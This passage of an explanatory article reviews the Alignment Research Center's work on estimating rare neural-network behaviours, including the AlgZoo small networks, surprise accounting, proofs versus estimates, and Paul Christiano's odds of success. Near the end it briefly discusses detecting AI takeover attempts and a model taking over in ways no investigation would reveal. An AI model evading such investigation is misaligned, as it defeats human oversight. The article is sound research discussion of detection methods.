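Matolcsi also worries that searching for explanations could take too much computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up the available computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters for deception. In early 2025, ARC hoped to design a score that would direct the search to the important parts, but Matolcsi saw no way to do this.

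ARC has since dropped that idea, according to the 2026 reply. It now wants a single explanation of the whole model, learned during training and containing about as many numbers as the model has parameters. The explanation would cover all the structure the network has learned, and the estimator would work out the remaining unstructured details by spending more compute.

This means ARC no longer has to decide which parts of the network to explain, but it still has to decide which facts about the data to model. ARC hopes to model whatever facts help to predict the network's training loss, since the network can't have learned anything else. The reply acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious. They also make it easier to tell whether ARC has failed, because ARC can no longer dismiss an unexplained part of a network as unimportant.

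Matolcsi also complained in 2025 that ARC's work on low-probability estimation amounted to a simple method that lost to importance sampling and a theorem about a toy setting. ARC's published results now partly answer this complaint, since Wu and colleagues have beaten sampling on rare events, but only in random networks.

### Small networks that learned a task

Matolcsi said it would give him hope if a single method explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* is a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC takes explaining a network to mean producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. The three networks that ARC describes in detail all do the task Gabriel Wu used, which is outputting the position of the second-largest number in a list.

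| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully explained |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less explained; the estimate roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly explained; no estimate that competes with sampling |

The smallest network receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to say which is smaller. Its answer depends on whether

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

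is positive or negative. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are always positive, but they take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, it's enough to check which coefficient is larger to know that the answer is right. The other two regions lie along the line x₀ = x₁, and there the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer along a line that is tilted from the correct one by about 1/4,096 of a radian, on both sides of the origin. All directions are equally likely for a pair of Gaussian numbers, so the error rate is

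(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This estimate is very close to the measured rate. ARC's researchers computed the estimate from the weights of a trained network in a few operations, without needing to see any wrong answers. Measuring the rate to within 10% by sampling would take about 1.3 million runs.

ARC's second test of an explanation is called surprise accounting. Each fact that the researchers had to check counts as a number of bits, depending on how unlikely it would be by chance. A coefficient's sign counts as one bit, and two coefficients agreeing to one part in 2,048 counts as 11. The explanation of the smallest network adds up to about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total, including any remaining surprise, is no more than the amount of selection that training applied. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard for this network.

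Checking regions one by one is infeasible for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. For the 432-parameter network, they instead looked for features, which are quantities that the neurons encode. One of its 16 neurons roughly records the largest number up to the one before last. Others compare the latest number with the largest so far, sometimes leaving one position out.

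These features inspired ARC's researchers to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which is 99% accurate. But the features explain only five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the researchers haven't accounted for the errors in their approximate descriptions. ARC says that matching sampling on the trained network would be a major research breakthrough, and has set it as a public challenge.

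A commenter on Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) claimed to have met the challenge with a calculation that matched the sampled accuracy to six decimal places. The code was private, an AI model had written the summary, and nobody in the discussion confirmed the result. The close match is also a reason for doubt, because a sampled accuracy is reliable to six decimal places only after more than 100 billion runs. The two figures may well have come from the same samples.

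### Proofs and estimates

A proof would give developers more assurance than an estimate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input, which gives its exact accuracy. This is feasible for a model that reads four numbers between 0 and 63, because there are about 17 million possible inputs, but impossible for one that reads 20 such numbers, because there are about 10³⁶.

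Gross and colleagues wrote shorter proofs based on how the networks work. A short proof takes less computation because it bounds many inputs at once, but it has to allow for the worst case in each group, so the guaranteed accuracy is usually lower than the true one. They found that a more faithful understanding of a network led to tighter bounds. Their main difficulty was small errors with no apparent structure, because a proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction. An estimator can assume that such errors mostly cancel.

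The difference is very large for rare events. If a failure requires 30 conditions, each true for half of all inputs, presuming independence gives a probability of about one in a billion and takes almost no computation. But the conditions might always be true together, so if nothing else is known, the best provable upper bound is 1/2, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 500 million. To prove a smaller upper bound, researchers have to establish how the conditions are related, which in the worst case means checking about a billion combinations.

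A proof that a model is at least 95% accurate also does little to help a developer worried about one failure in a billion, since the model could still fail on up to 5% of inputs. To rule out a failure rate above one in a billion, a proof must account for all but at most a billionth of the inputs.

### Whether interpretability has helped

No published work seems to have used learned features or circuits (groups of connected neurons that perform a recognizable function) to make an estimate of a rare language-model behavior more accurate. Open Philanthropy hoped for such a result when it asked for better activation extrapolation.

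The ten-parameter network is the closest example, because a traditional interpretability explanation of it gives an accurate estimate of a fairly rare error. Angell and colleagues made sampling more efficient by changing activations, but their estimates still came from harmful answers.

In the 432-parameter network, researchers found meaningful features but still had no adequate estimate. Rare events make this problem worse. A description that predicts a network's behavior on 99% of inputs would usually count as a success in interpretability. But if the network fails on one input in a billion, the remaining 1% of inputs is ten million times larger than the set of failures, so every failure could be among the inputs that the description gets wrong.

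*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that good white-box estimation for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models", so ARC's contest starts with random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, describes the agenda as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Mathematicians and physicists are often surprised by the result of a calculation, but he says that in essentially every case they have eventually understood it.

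The riskier assumption is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. People discovered mathematical phenomena by hand and could explain them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behavior in neural networks, and Christiano hopes it can find the explanations too. He puts the chance of this below 50%.

Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend this to models trained on real data, and answer questions that sampling can't feasibly answer. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, while his own estimate was about 0%. The success with random networks doesn't seem to have made ARC more optimistic, although the 10–20% estimate may not have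 assumed the same deadline.

Christiano thinks a 10% chance is worth pursuing because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He says that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone, so outsiders could treat another year without progress on the 432-parameter network as evidence against the second bet.

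One commenter replied that the agenda was a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture is false. Someone answered that the agenda might well fail but had little to do with P = NP. ARC needs explanations only for structure that training was able to find, which is a much narrower requirement.

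One commenter objected that alignment isn't a property of a model's computation, because whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on the person, the context and the consequences. On this view, even a complete explanation of the weights wouldn't reveal which differences matter. Another commenter asked what would ensure that a loss function built from explanations kept its intended meaning. Christiano answered that ARC is working on quantities with precise definitions and will later move on to observable events. For concepts without a good definition, he said he has some ideas, but they are "far from a complete story".

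Asked about chess programs, Christiano described what he thinks ARC could do without such concepts. An estimator would never report that a program wasn't trying to win, but it would give a lower probability of winning, because a correct explanation has to include whatever makes the program play badly. To detect a takeover attempt, developers could estimate the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. Christiano expects that probability to rise sharply when an attempt begins, unless the model could take over in a way that no investigation would reveal.

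Other commenters asked whether the method would work for models that keep learning after release, or for many agents interacting over a long time. One also warned that compact explanations of how a model performs its tasks could help developers build more capable models.
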